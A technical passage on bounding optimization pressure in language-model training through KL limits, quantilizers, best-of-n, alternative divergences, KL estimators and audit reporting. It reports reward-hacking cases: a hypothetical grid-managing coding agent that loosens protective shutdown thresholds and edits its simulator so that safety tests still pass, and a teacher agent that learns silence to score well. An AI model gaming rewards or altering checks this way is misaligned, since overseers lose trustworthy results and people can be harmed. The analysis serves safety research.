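For a given KL divergence K, quantilizers also have the lowest possible cap on how many times as likely a response can become, relative to the reference policy. K is an average log probability ratio, which cannot exceed the largest log ratio, so any policy with divergence K must make some response at least exp(K) times as likely. At 3.17 nats, the cap is 24 for a quantilizer and 64 for best-of-64.

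#### Hidden benefits and hidden costs

The cost argument assumes that whatever the proxy omits can only make things worse. Carey splits true performance into the proxy reward and a hidden part. If the hidden part averages at least −k under the demonstrations and never exceeds c, a quantilizer's average performance is at least its proxy reward minus

k/w + c·(1−w)/w

Suppose 99% of demonstrations earn one point of hidden reward and the other 1% lose 99. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless, but a quantilizer with w = 0.01 could pick only from the bad 1% and lose 99 points every time. This is the largest loss the formula allows with k = 0 and c = 1. The formula gives no guarantee if the hidden reward has no upper limit.

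Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. The quantilizers achieved higher true reward than reinforcement learning on all three tasks. They were clearly better than imitating all the demonstrations on only one task, and only at w = 0.01. They did somewhat worse on the other two, including the pinball game, which was the only task to which the guarantee applied. A network trained to imitate a quantilizer may exceed the quantilizer's density-ratio cap, and a model distilled from best-of-n may likewise exceed the cap for best-of-n.

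#### Several actions in a row

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The caps on how much more likely each action can become multiply across steps, so an agent that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a whole sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Likewise, applying best-of-16 separately to eight blocks of a response allows a ratio of up to 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, for the complete response. Best-of-16 must choose among complete responses to keep that ratio at or below 16.

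The LessWrong wiki page *Quantilization* (2024) calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That description fits an agent whose possible plans are hard to sample. A language model can easily sample complete answers, so the main obstacle to quantilizing a single answer is the compute needed for the extra samples.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a KL limit can fail to bound the average proxy reward. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, and the proxy has heavy tails under the reference policy, meaning that the chance of a score above t eventually exceeds any exponentially shrinking function of t. Then for any target and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average proxy reward above the target.

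To construct it, the proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above it to c/t. The average score then rises by at least about c. If P(t) is the original probability of scoring above t, the K is at most about

(c/t) · log( 1/P(t) )

With heavy tails, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so K shrinks to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is P(t) = 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising this to 1% increases the average score by about 15 points and uses 0.15 nats. Scores above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising this to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 points but uses only 0.0003 nats, and raising it to one in 1,000 adds about 1,500 points and uses 0.03 nats.

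These policies leave almost all responses unchanged. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average must approach the reference policy's as K goes to zero, so the huge proxy gain comes with no real improvement. This holds even if the error depends on the true reward.

For such a reward, Z, the average of exp(r/β), is infinite at every β, so the tilted policy does not exist and β cannot be converted to a number of samples. Real models produce a finite set of texts, which keeps Z finite, but a few extreme scores can still dominate it.

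Training might not find these low-KL policies. The researchers think that with a fixed penalty, reward and K would more likely both keep growing, which could still improve the true reward. They are more worried about a ceiling on K. Under a ceiling, a policy could adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error and how extreme those errors are. Once exploits provide nearly all of the average score, making them half as frequent nearly halves the score, while losing the improvement in ordinary answers lowers it by only a few points. The policy would therefore use its KL budget on exploits, and the quality of its ordinary answers would return to the reference level.

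A density-ratio cap limits the harm here, but it does not ensure that selection raises the true reward. The paper proves that when independent errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true reward, raising a quantilizer's threshold eventually returns the average true reward to the reference policy's level, as happens with best-of-n.

#### Light-tailed errors

With independent errors and sufficiently light tails, the result reverses. The tilting factor splits into two:

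exp( (true + error)/β ) = exp( true/β ) · exp( error/β )

Because the true reward and the error are independent, the tilted policy has the same distribution of true reward as it would with a perfect proxy at the same β. The error only increases K. If both are normal and the error has a third of the true reward's variance, K is a third larger than it would be without the error. If the true reward has no upper limit, its average rises without limit as β falls.

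The guarantee requires the error to be independent of the true reward. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, yet selecting for higher and higher proxy scores brings the average true reward back to zero, because only these mediocre responses have errors large enough to produce the highest scores.

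#### Evidence from reward models

The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores were approximately normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores also looked approximately normal.

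Sampling reveals little about the far tail of the reward distribution, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method for finding adversarial prompts. The best sequence scored only about 2.2, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points. Ordinary selection among samples raises the average reward far more at the same KL divergence.

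These results suggest that KL limits on these two models don't fail in the way the theorem describes. A higher-scoring sequence could still exist, since the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Light tails also don't explain why policies overoptimize reward models in experiments. The researchers attribute this to errors that depend on the true reward, as in their counterexample. They expect heavy tails to be more of a problem for future rewards taken from the real world, such as trading profits.

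### Clipping the reward

Limiting each response's reward to a fixed range gives the tilted policy a density-ratio cap. If rewards run from 0 to R, then exp(r/β) is at most exp(R/β) and Z is at least 1, so no response becomes more than

exp(R/β)

times as likely. To match best-of-64's cap of 64, β must be at least 0.24R. At β = 0.05R, the cap is 485 million, which is too weak to guarantee anything about a one-in-a-million harm.

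Clipping works well in LawrenceC's example. Capping rewards at 100 makes the bad sentence tie with the best ordinary ones. At β = 10, the tilted policy then raises the average reward of ordinary sentences from 50 to 90 while returning the bad sentence only once in 100,000 answers, which no β could achieve without clipping.

The limit on reward has to apply to each response. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that applying a bounded function to the average reward does not help, because a heavy-tailed policy can get close to the function's maximum with almost no KL divergence, so the penalty favors it. Clipping can also introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

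### Chi-squared and Rényi limits

A developer can keep the original rewards and use a divergence that gives more weight to large density ratios than KL does. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average density ratio over the new policy's responses, minus one. KL averages the log of the ratio, so a response that becomes a million times as likely counts as 13.8 in KL and as a million in χ².

For an event with reference probability p, a limit on χ² gives

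q ≤ p + √( χ² · p(1−p) )

Mroueh proves that the χ² divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is at most (n−1)²/(2n−1), or roughly n/2. For best-of-64 the bound is 31.25, and any policy with that divergence gives a response that is one-in-a-million under the reference policy at most 0.56% of the time.

Rényi divergences form a family that runs from KL to the density-ratio cap. The order α sets how much weight large ratios get. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity the divergence becomes the log of the largest density ratio. Mroueh's upper bound for best-of-n is

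(1/(α−1)) · log( nᵅ / (α(n−1) + 1) )

If a policy's Rényi divergence from the reference is D at some order α > 1, an event with probability p under the reference has probability at most (p·exp(D))^((α−1)/α) under the policy. For each divergence measure, the table uses the upper bound for best-of-64 and shows the highest probability that any policy with that divergence could give an event.

| Measure | Value for best-of-64 | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event |
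|---|---|---|
| KL | 3.17 nats | 27% |
| Chi-squared | 31.25 | 0.56% |
| Rényi, order 4 | 3.70 nats | 0.05% |
| Rényi, order 10 | 3.90 nats | 0.013% |
| Largest density ratio | 64 | 0.0064% |

The Rényi values differ little from the KL value, but the guarantees differ by a factor of thousands. A count such as "equivalent to best-of-64" therefore gives a much stronger safety guarantee if it matches the policies on the largest density ratio than if it matches them on KL.

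Some alternatives to a KL limit are no stricter. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under a limit on total variation, an optimal agent raises the probability only of actions that are best under the proxy. A limit of 1% would let it take such an action 1% of the time even if the reference policy never did, whereas a KL limit rules out any response that has zero probability under the reference policy.

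#### A guarantee for the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use χ² to bound the true reward from below. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the reference policy's responses, and measure gains in standard deviations. Their theorem states that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √((1−ρ²)·χ²) )

The idea of the proof is to write the standardized proxy as ρ times the true reward plus √(1−ρ²) times an uncorrelated error with variance 1. Moving to the new policy can raise the average error by at most √χ², and any remaining proxy gain must come from the true reward.

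The theorem gives a cautious choice of n for best-of-n. Suppose ρ = 0.8 and the proxy scores are normal. Best-of-5 raises the proxy by 1.16 standard deviations and has a χ² of 1.78, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.45 standard deviations. Best-of-6 gives almost the same guarantee, and larger n gives a weaker one. Beyond n = 21 the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement, and at n = 64 it allows a fall of 1.3 standard deviations. If the errors were also normal and independent, best-of-64 would raise the true reward by about 1.9 standard deviations. The theorem's bound is much lower because it assumes nothing about the errors' tails.

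The correlation must be the true one, however, and rare errors can distort an estimate of it. An error of 1,000 points on one response in a million adds 1 to the proxy's variance, as much as an ordinary reward with a standard deviation of 1. A sample of 10,000 responses would miss the error 99% of the time, and the proxy would then look better than it is.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared χ² and KL penalties in language-model training, using a larger reward model as the true reward. At the best coefficient for each, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL. That difference is about half the standard deviation across KL runs, which was 0.27. The reference policy scored 16.37 and training without a penalty gave 9.16, so most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all.

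In simulations where actions have lasting effects, it mattered more whether the penalty compared only actions or also the states the policy reaches. A policy that gives diabetic patients slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in each action, but the patients' glucose levels end up very different. In this simulation, penalizing divergence in both states and actions improved on the reference policy, while penalizing divergence in actions alone did not. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but they can differ for an agent.

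### When the reference policy is unsafe

All these limits are relative to the reference policy, so they guarantee little if that policy is often harmful. If 5% of a model's programs contain a security flaw and the reward model scores them above the others, best-of-64 returns a flawed program 96% of the time. Even a 1% rate can become 47%. A density-ratio cap of n is useful only when the reference probability of harm is well below 1/n. Keeping harm below one in 10,000 with best-of-64 requires a reference rate below about one in 640,000. To show that the rate is this low with 95% confidence, a developer would need roughly 1.9 million reference samples with no failures.

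Cohen and colleagues object that even if people trust the humans a model imitates, the reference policy is only a prediction of what those humans would do. Suppose the humans would never take some action, but the model takes it 1% of the time because it is uncertain. The humans' policy is then only 0.01 nats from the model's. A new policy identical to the model has a K of zero, but its KL divergence from the humans' policy is infinite. Training penalizes an imitator much more for leaving out something people do than for including a few things they never do.

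#### The cost of switching to a new behavior

Their main theorem shows that this problem is worse in unfamiliar situations. It concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. Each explanation has a variant that agrees with it until some event that has never happened, then switches to maximizing the proxy reward. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, its prior weight is at least about 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Both fit the training data equally well, because the event has not occurred.

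The imitator must therefore assign the switch a probability of about 2^(−Δ), so a policy that always switches has a divergence K of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. With Δ = 100, this is 69 nats, less than the divergence of some of the reasoning models measured earlier. Best-of-64 would make the same switch with a probability of at most 64 · 2^(−100), or about 5 × 10⁻²⁹. The density-ratio cap is still measured against an imperfect imitation, but it prevents a policy from routinely making a switch that the imitator gives such a small probability.

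More training data barely helps, because the theorem's limit depends on the amount of data only in that simple events gradually stop being new. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the length of the shortest description of an event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

#### A teacher that stops talking

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model, as the reference policy. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. With a fixed KL penalty, the agent either never improved or found a high-scoring strategy and then ignored the penalty. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, equivalent to 60,000 or 1.3 billion samples.

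With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward, and silence left room for more replies. Most of the KL came from the first few turns. After that, the reference model assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent also moved toward silence, but less successfully. GPT-3.5 rated the reference model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

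In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, empty messages were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the KL per token was lower. A low KL per token can therefore hide a permanent change in behavior for which the policy incurred the KL at the start.

The experiment shows how little KL divergence a policy needs to switch to a simple pattern, but the pattern was harmless and the reward was crude. The theorem assumes that reward-maximizing behavior is simple to describe, which the experiment did not test. Real language models are also not ideal Bayesian imitators.

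As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the humans' behavior assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, this policy never gives an action a higher probability than the humans do, so a KL budget measured from it also holds when measured from the humans. No one has yet found a practical way to compute this policy for a language model.

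### Rewards for outcomes

The case for any limit on optimization is strongest if unlimited optimization of an imperfect reward ends in disaster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that it does when the reward depends only on outcomes and the agent is capable enough. In their example, a coding agent manages a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would not be able to do enough of this to cause a blackout.

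Their model compares two baselines. An agent that acts without any information does little, so the world stays roughly as good as it was. An agent that perfectly optimizes an unrelated reward usually reaches an outcome with a value near zero. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two. To stay above it while fully optimizing a proxy, the proxy must contain at least

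(1/a) · D(V, v)

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is slightly above the value reached with an unrelated reward, and D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two yes-or-no distributions with probabilities V and v. The attainability a is the chance that an informed agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and a = one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so training would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons.

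This number depends on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues also consider the case where outcomes fall into known categories and those in the same category share a reward, and argue that attainability could still be tiny. But if the categories are so broad that an agent can always reach any of them, a is 1 and the minimum falls to 2.3 bits. The main question is therefore how well reward models generalize to outcomes that only a very capable agent could reach, and the theorem doesn't answer it.

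They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However tight the limit on how much information a proxy may contain, some proxy within that limit, combined with some KL penalty, gives better results than acting without information, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. This fits the earlier result that a weak tilt raises the true reward whenever the two rewards are positively correlated under the reference policy. They prove only that a suitable penalty exists, not how large it is or where catastrophe begins.

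*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a similar model but finds a plateau instead of a catastrophe, because its unevaluated responses are on average no worse than the reference policy's. Marklund and colleagues assume that most outcomes a capable agent can reach are far worse than what would happen without the agent. Under their assumption, a KL limit can prevent disaster, even if the same limit would only reduce improvement in the first model.

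## Measuring and auditing optimization pressure

Someone who sets a KL limit must measure K to keep the training run under it, and someone else may want to measure K to check the result. Nobody can compute K exactly for a real model, and the usual estimates have errors. Some common penalties also do not reduce K in the way their formulas suggest.

### Keeping K near a target

Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β after each training batch, using this rule:

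e = (K − target) / target, with e kept between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1·e)

If the target is 10 nats and K is 10.5, β rises by 0.5%. If K is 12 or more, β rises by 2%, the most the rule allows.

The rule steers K towards a target but does not cap K. K starts at zero, so β falls by 2% per batch until K reaches 80% of the target. If that takes 100 batches, β drops to 13% of its initial value. K can then overshoot the target, and β takes at least 35 batches to double.

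A late correction can also damage the run. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive coefficient gained reward and then lost it partway through training. According to the paper, the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward.

*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) combined an adaptive coefficient with a cap on K. The researchers discarded every run that ended with K above 20 nats, because in their experience larger values coincided with repetitive reward hacking. To enforce a cap during training, a developer can instead stop when K gets close to it and keep the last checkpoint below it.

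### Estimating K from samples

All the common estimators start from the log density ratio of a response sampled from the new policy:

ℓ = log( q(y) / p(y) )

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three ways of turning ℓ into an estimate of K:

k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ²/2

k3 = ℓ + exp(−ℓ) − 1

The average of k1 is exactly K, but k1 is often negative for a single response. k2 is never negative but is biased, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives its average as half the variance of ℓ plus half of K². k3 is k1 plus a term that averages zero, provided the new policy can still produce everything the reference policy can. This term keeps k3 from going negative and cancels much of the noise when the policies are close.

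Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The table gives the bias of k2 and the standard deviation of each estimator for a single sample, both relative to the true K. The first two rows are Schulman's results, and the third extends the same example to 10 nats.

| True K (nats) | Bias of k2 | Spread of k1 | Spread of k2 | Spread of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
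| 0.005 | 0.2% | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2 | 1.73 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 500% | 0.45 | 4.7 | 2,200 |

From the first two rows, Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better. At 10 nats, k1 is much better. Its standard deviation is 4.5 nats, so 2,000 responses give a standard error of 0.1. k2 averages 60 nats instead of 10. k3 is still correct on average, but only because of responses that were common under the reference policy and almost never occur under the new one. A sample of 2,000 will usually contain none of them, and k3 then comes out at about 9 nats, which converts to 22,000 samples instead of 60,000.

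Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, saw this problem in a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 continuations of each of 512 prompts. The model's K was 6.76 nats. With one continuation per prompt, k1 had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats, while k3 averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The errors were worst on neutral and negative prompts, where the original model often wrote negative reviews and the trained one rarely did. They attribute k3's low average to numerical instability, but missing rare responses would also lower it, by up to one nat.

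*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that k3 can have infinite variance. In four trials of 10,000 samples each, with a true divergence of 1.13 nats, the k1 estimate was always within 0.01 nats of the true value, while the k3 estimates ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 nats. The lowest k3 estimate converts to about 4 equivalent samples, and the true divergence to about 7.

Training code usually applies the formulas to each token and adds up the results. This makes k3 much steadier, because two policies differ less on one token than on a whole response. Amini and colleagues recommend computing the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled response. This estimate is unbiased and never negative. In their test, its standard deviation was 0.11 nats, and matching that with k1 would take about twice as many responses.

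### Penalties that do not minimize K

An accurate estimate of K can still be useless as a penalty, because training uses only the penalty's gradient, not its value. The gradient of K is the average of ℓ times the gradient of log q(y), so a correct penalty discourages each response in proportion to ℓ.

PPO code typically subtracts the KL penalty from the reward as a plain number, while GRPO code adds it to the training loss and differentiates it. Liu and colleagues worked out the weight each choice puts on a response.

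| Penalty | Weight on a response | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| k1 subtracted from the reward | ℓ | Reduces K |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | None on average, only noise |
| k2 in the loss | ℓ | Reduces K |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − exp(−ℓ) | Reduces a different divergence |

k2 is therefore a poor estimate of K but a correct penalty. k1 in the loss has no average effect because the reference policy disappears when we differentiate. The last row is the standard form in GRPO, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) identifies its gradient as that of the KL in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the new one.

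The direction of the KL matters most for rare responses. If training has made a response a million times as likely, the correct weight is 13.8, but k3 in the loss gives it a weight of 1. Suppose one response in a million scores one point above all the others, and β = 0.1. With a true KL penalty, the optimal policy returns that response 2.2% of the time. With the reversed KL, the optimal policy returns it 90% of the time, and this share would stay close to 1 − β however much rarer the response was. Training has to find the response first, but the penalty would then do little to limit how often the policy returns it. The conversion from β to a number of samples assumes the tilted policy, so it does not apply to a run that used k3 in the loss.

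Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen math model with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.5. Putting the k1 estimator of KL divergence in the loss gave nearly the same training curves as using no penalty. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with k1 in the loss ended farther from the reference policy than one trained without a penalty. In the smaller model, using the k2 estimator in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference than using k3 did.

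Training can be stable even when the penalty has the wrong gradient. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math problems. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, unstable with k1 in the loss, and collapsed with k3 in the reward. Putting k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, produced better models both on math and on college science questions outside the training data.

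Training on responses from a slightly older version of the policy adds another error. Shah and colleagues note that all four penalties they tested have biased gradients in that case. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a correction that multiplies each token's k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the older policy's. Shah and colleagues note that such token-level corrections target the KL at each token rather than the K of the whole response.

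### What an auditor needs

To measure K independently, an auditor needs the reference policy, log-probabilities from both models and a set of prompts. The auditor also needs the reward to interpret the result.

#### The reference policy

A policy's probabilities depend on its sampling settings as well as its weights, so an auditor who used the wrong temperature would get the wrong K. Ziegler and colleagues sampled their reference model at a temperature of 0.7 for text continuation, which makes common responses more common, and they measured K from that adjusted model. In the two-outcome case, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the reference probability of the long response from 20% to 12%. A policy that gives the long response 60% of the time then has a K of 0.64 nats instead of 0.38.

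Some methods remove unlikely tokens before sampling. If the auditor applies one to the reference model, any response that contains a removed token has a reference probability of zero, and K becomes infinite.

#### The log-probabilities

The responses have to be fresh samples from the policy under audit, so an auditor cannot use saved training responses or a public dataset. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the k3 average no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction when the tokens come from any other source.

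Software can also affect the measured K. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the programs used for generation and training can differ in implementation. In models that send each input to a few specialized subnetworks, the two programs may even choose different subnetworks for the same input. A useful first check is to run identical weights in both programs and measure K between them. K should be zero, so any other value is measurement error.

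#### The prompts

An average K can hide differences between prompts. An average of 3 nats, or about 54 samples, could mean 0 nats on half the prompts and 6 nats, or about 1,100 samples, on the other half. If training moved the policy on only 1% of prompts, a random set of 100 prompts would have a 37% chance of including none of them, and it would take about 300 prompts to include at least one with 95% confidence.

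Developers also filter prompts before training. For one group of agent tasks, DeepSeek kept only the 4,417 that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. K on those tasks does not directly measure how the model behaves on the tasks DeepSeek removed.

KL on the training task can still predict some effects on other tasks. Lambert describes experiments from *RL's Razor* in which KL on the new task's prompts explained 96% of the variation in how much a model forgot earlier tasks. Those experiments averaged over the original model's responses, so they measured KL in the opposite direction from the K in a KL penalty.

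#### The reward

Because K also includes drift unrelated to reward, the auditor should compare the n that matches K with the n that matches the policy's mean score. If the n that matches the score is far smaller, much of the divergence is probably drift. The comparison must use exactly the same reward as training, including any rescaling, length penalty or bonus for correct formatting.

### Adding up rounds

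Developers usually train a model in several stages, and the K values of the stages do not simply add up. Suppose training moves a policy from p to q and then from q to s. The log density ratio of s to p is the sum of the ratios for the two stages, so averaging over responses from s gives

K(s from p) = K(s from q) + average over s of log(q/p)

The last term would equal the first stage's K if we averaged it over responses from q. If the second stage favors the same responses as the first, the average over s is higher, so the total exceeds the sum.

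When best-of-n is applied in stages with the same reward, the sample counts multiply, so best-of-16 applied to a best-of-64 policy is best-of-1,024. The two stages have KL divergences of 1.84 and 3.17 nats, which sum to 5.0, but the KL divergence of best-of-1,024 is 5.9 nats. Converting the sum to a sample count would give only about 406.

Penalized training compounds much faster when developers reset the reference policy before each round, because the values of 1/β add up. With normally distributed rewards, K is proportional to the square of their sum, so four equal rounds produce 16 times the K of one round.

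| Rounds of 2 nats | Sum over rounds (nats) | K from the original policy (nats) | Equivalent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 19 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8,100 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 180 million |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

A developer could therefore report that no round exceeded 2 nats while the final policy was 32 nats from where it started. The divergence may compound less in real runs, because rewards can have an upper limit and training may stop short of the optimum.

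*Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL term increasingly dominated the loss in long runs and left the policy almost unable to improve, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one. Each reset returns the measured K to zero without changing the trained policy.

*Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how resetting the reference policy affected an agent playing the Atari game Freeway. The agent ended 0.19 nats from its initial policy with a fixed reference, 0.38 with periodic resets, and 0.74 with resets at every update. Its average game score was highest with periodic resets, at 38.1, compared with 34.5 with a fixed reference and 26.0 with resets at every update. This gives developers a reason to reset the reference policy periodically during training.

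A KL limit can allow resets if the audit always measures K from one fixed origin. The developer has to choose that origin before training and keep its weights. The choice matters because, in an earlier example, ordinary instruction tuning had already moved the Qwen model 9 to 23 nats from its base model. Measurements between stages are still useful for finding where the divergence came from.

### Selection outside the training run

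Some optimization never appears in the K of a training run, or appears in the wrong stage.

#### Selection at deployment

A company may train a policy and then serve the best of several samples from it. An auditor who runs the weights would measure only the optimization from training. Suppose rewards are normally distributed, training used 2 nats of KL, and the company then applies best-of-16 with the same reward. The formula for combining stages gives a total of 7.4 nats, or about 4,300 samples. Adding the KL of the two stages would give only 3.8 nats, or 125 samples, because it ignores that best-of-16 favors the responses that training had already made more likely.

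#### Filtering and distillation

Suppose a developer draws 64 responses to each prompt and fine-tunes a model on the best one. If that model becomes the reference policy for reinforcement learning, the recorded K starts at zero, although the model may already be close to best-of-64.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a larger version of this. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and search, then used them to generate training data for the final model, which itself went through thousands of further steps of reinforcement learning. Measuring K from the start of that last stage would leave out what the model had learned from the specialists. Measuring it from the base model would include that learning, but would not separate the effects of reward from those of ordinary imitation.

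#### Choosing runs and checkpoints

Developers usually train several versions and release the one that scores best. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for instance, searched over penalty strengths for each method and used the win rate in training to decide when to stop. An auditor can measure the K of the chosen checkpoint correctly, but the checkpoint's score is likely to be too high because it was chosen for scoring well.

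Suppose 20 checkpoints each answer half of all questions correctly. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, and if the errors are independent, the highest-scoring checkpoint will appear about 4 points better than it is. Smaller tests produce larger overestimates. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, mentions a ranking that was based on 36 examples and changed when the test grew to 500.

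#### Revising the reward

Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run, using new human comparisons of the policy's output. Retraining can correct errors that the policy has begun to exploit. It also gives the policy more chances to find what the labelers overlook, and the final K does not measure how many chances it had.

Restarting the policy each round, as in the most reliable method that Wolf and colleagues tested, makes the history even harder to see. K then covers only the last round, while a reward model trained on the pooled comparisons contains information from every round. A fixed origin does not help here, so an auditor would need a record of the reward versions.

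### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (InstructGPT) reports human ratings for a range of KL coefficients, including zero. Many technical reports provide less, but readers still need the reward's spread to convert each coefficient into an equivalent number of samples.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the exact formula for its KL penalty, the correction for old samples and the number of tasks of each kind, such as 24,667 for coding agents. Its description of the training method gives no value for β or K, so readers can reproduce the algorithm but cannot tell how far it moved the model. The two reports show that even a detailed account of a method can leave out the amount of optimization, though they are too few to establish what the whole industry discloses.

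The best-known legal thresholds use computing power. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. A threshold on computing power cannot replace a limit on K, because best-of-n at deployment changes a policy without any training, and a long training run with a strong penalty may barely change it.

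### A minimal report

A developer could describe the optimization behind a model in about a page:

1. **Origin:** the exact reference weights, temperature and other sampling settings.
2. **Final policy:** the weights and settings that users get, including any selection among several samples.
3. **K from the origin:** the mean in nats per response, its standard error, the median and 99th percentile across prompts, and the average response length.
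4. **Measurement:** the estimator, the number of fresh responses, and the K between identical weights in the two programs.
5. **Prompts:** where they came from, how many there were, and which ones the developer removed.
6. **Reward:** each version used, its spread under the reference policy, and the mean score before and after training.
7. **Penalty:** β over time, the form of the penalty, and every reset of the reference policy.
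8. **Selection:** the number of runs and checkpoints compared, the score used to choose among them, and any filtering of training responses.
9. **Sample-equivalent:** the n that matches K and the n that matches mean reward, both with the range across prompts.

An auditor with access to the weights could check the third entry directly. If a developer reported 5 nats and the auditor measured 6.0 with a standard error of 0.1 on the same prompts, the report would be wrong. The auditor should also choose some prompts after the developer submits the weights, so the developer cannot tune the policy to look unchanged on a known test set.

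The selection entry is much harder to verify. The final weights contain no record of how many checkpoints the developer discarded or how often someone revised the reward, so an auditor would need training logs and have to trust that they were complete. Even an accurate report would not show whether the true reward had improved.
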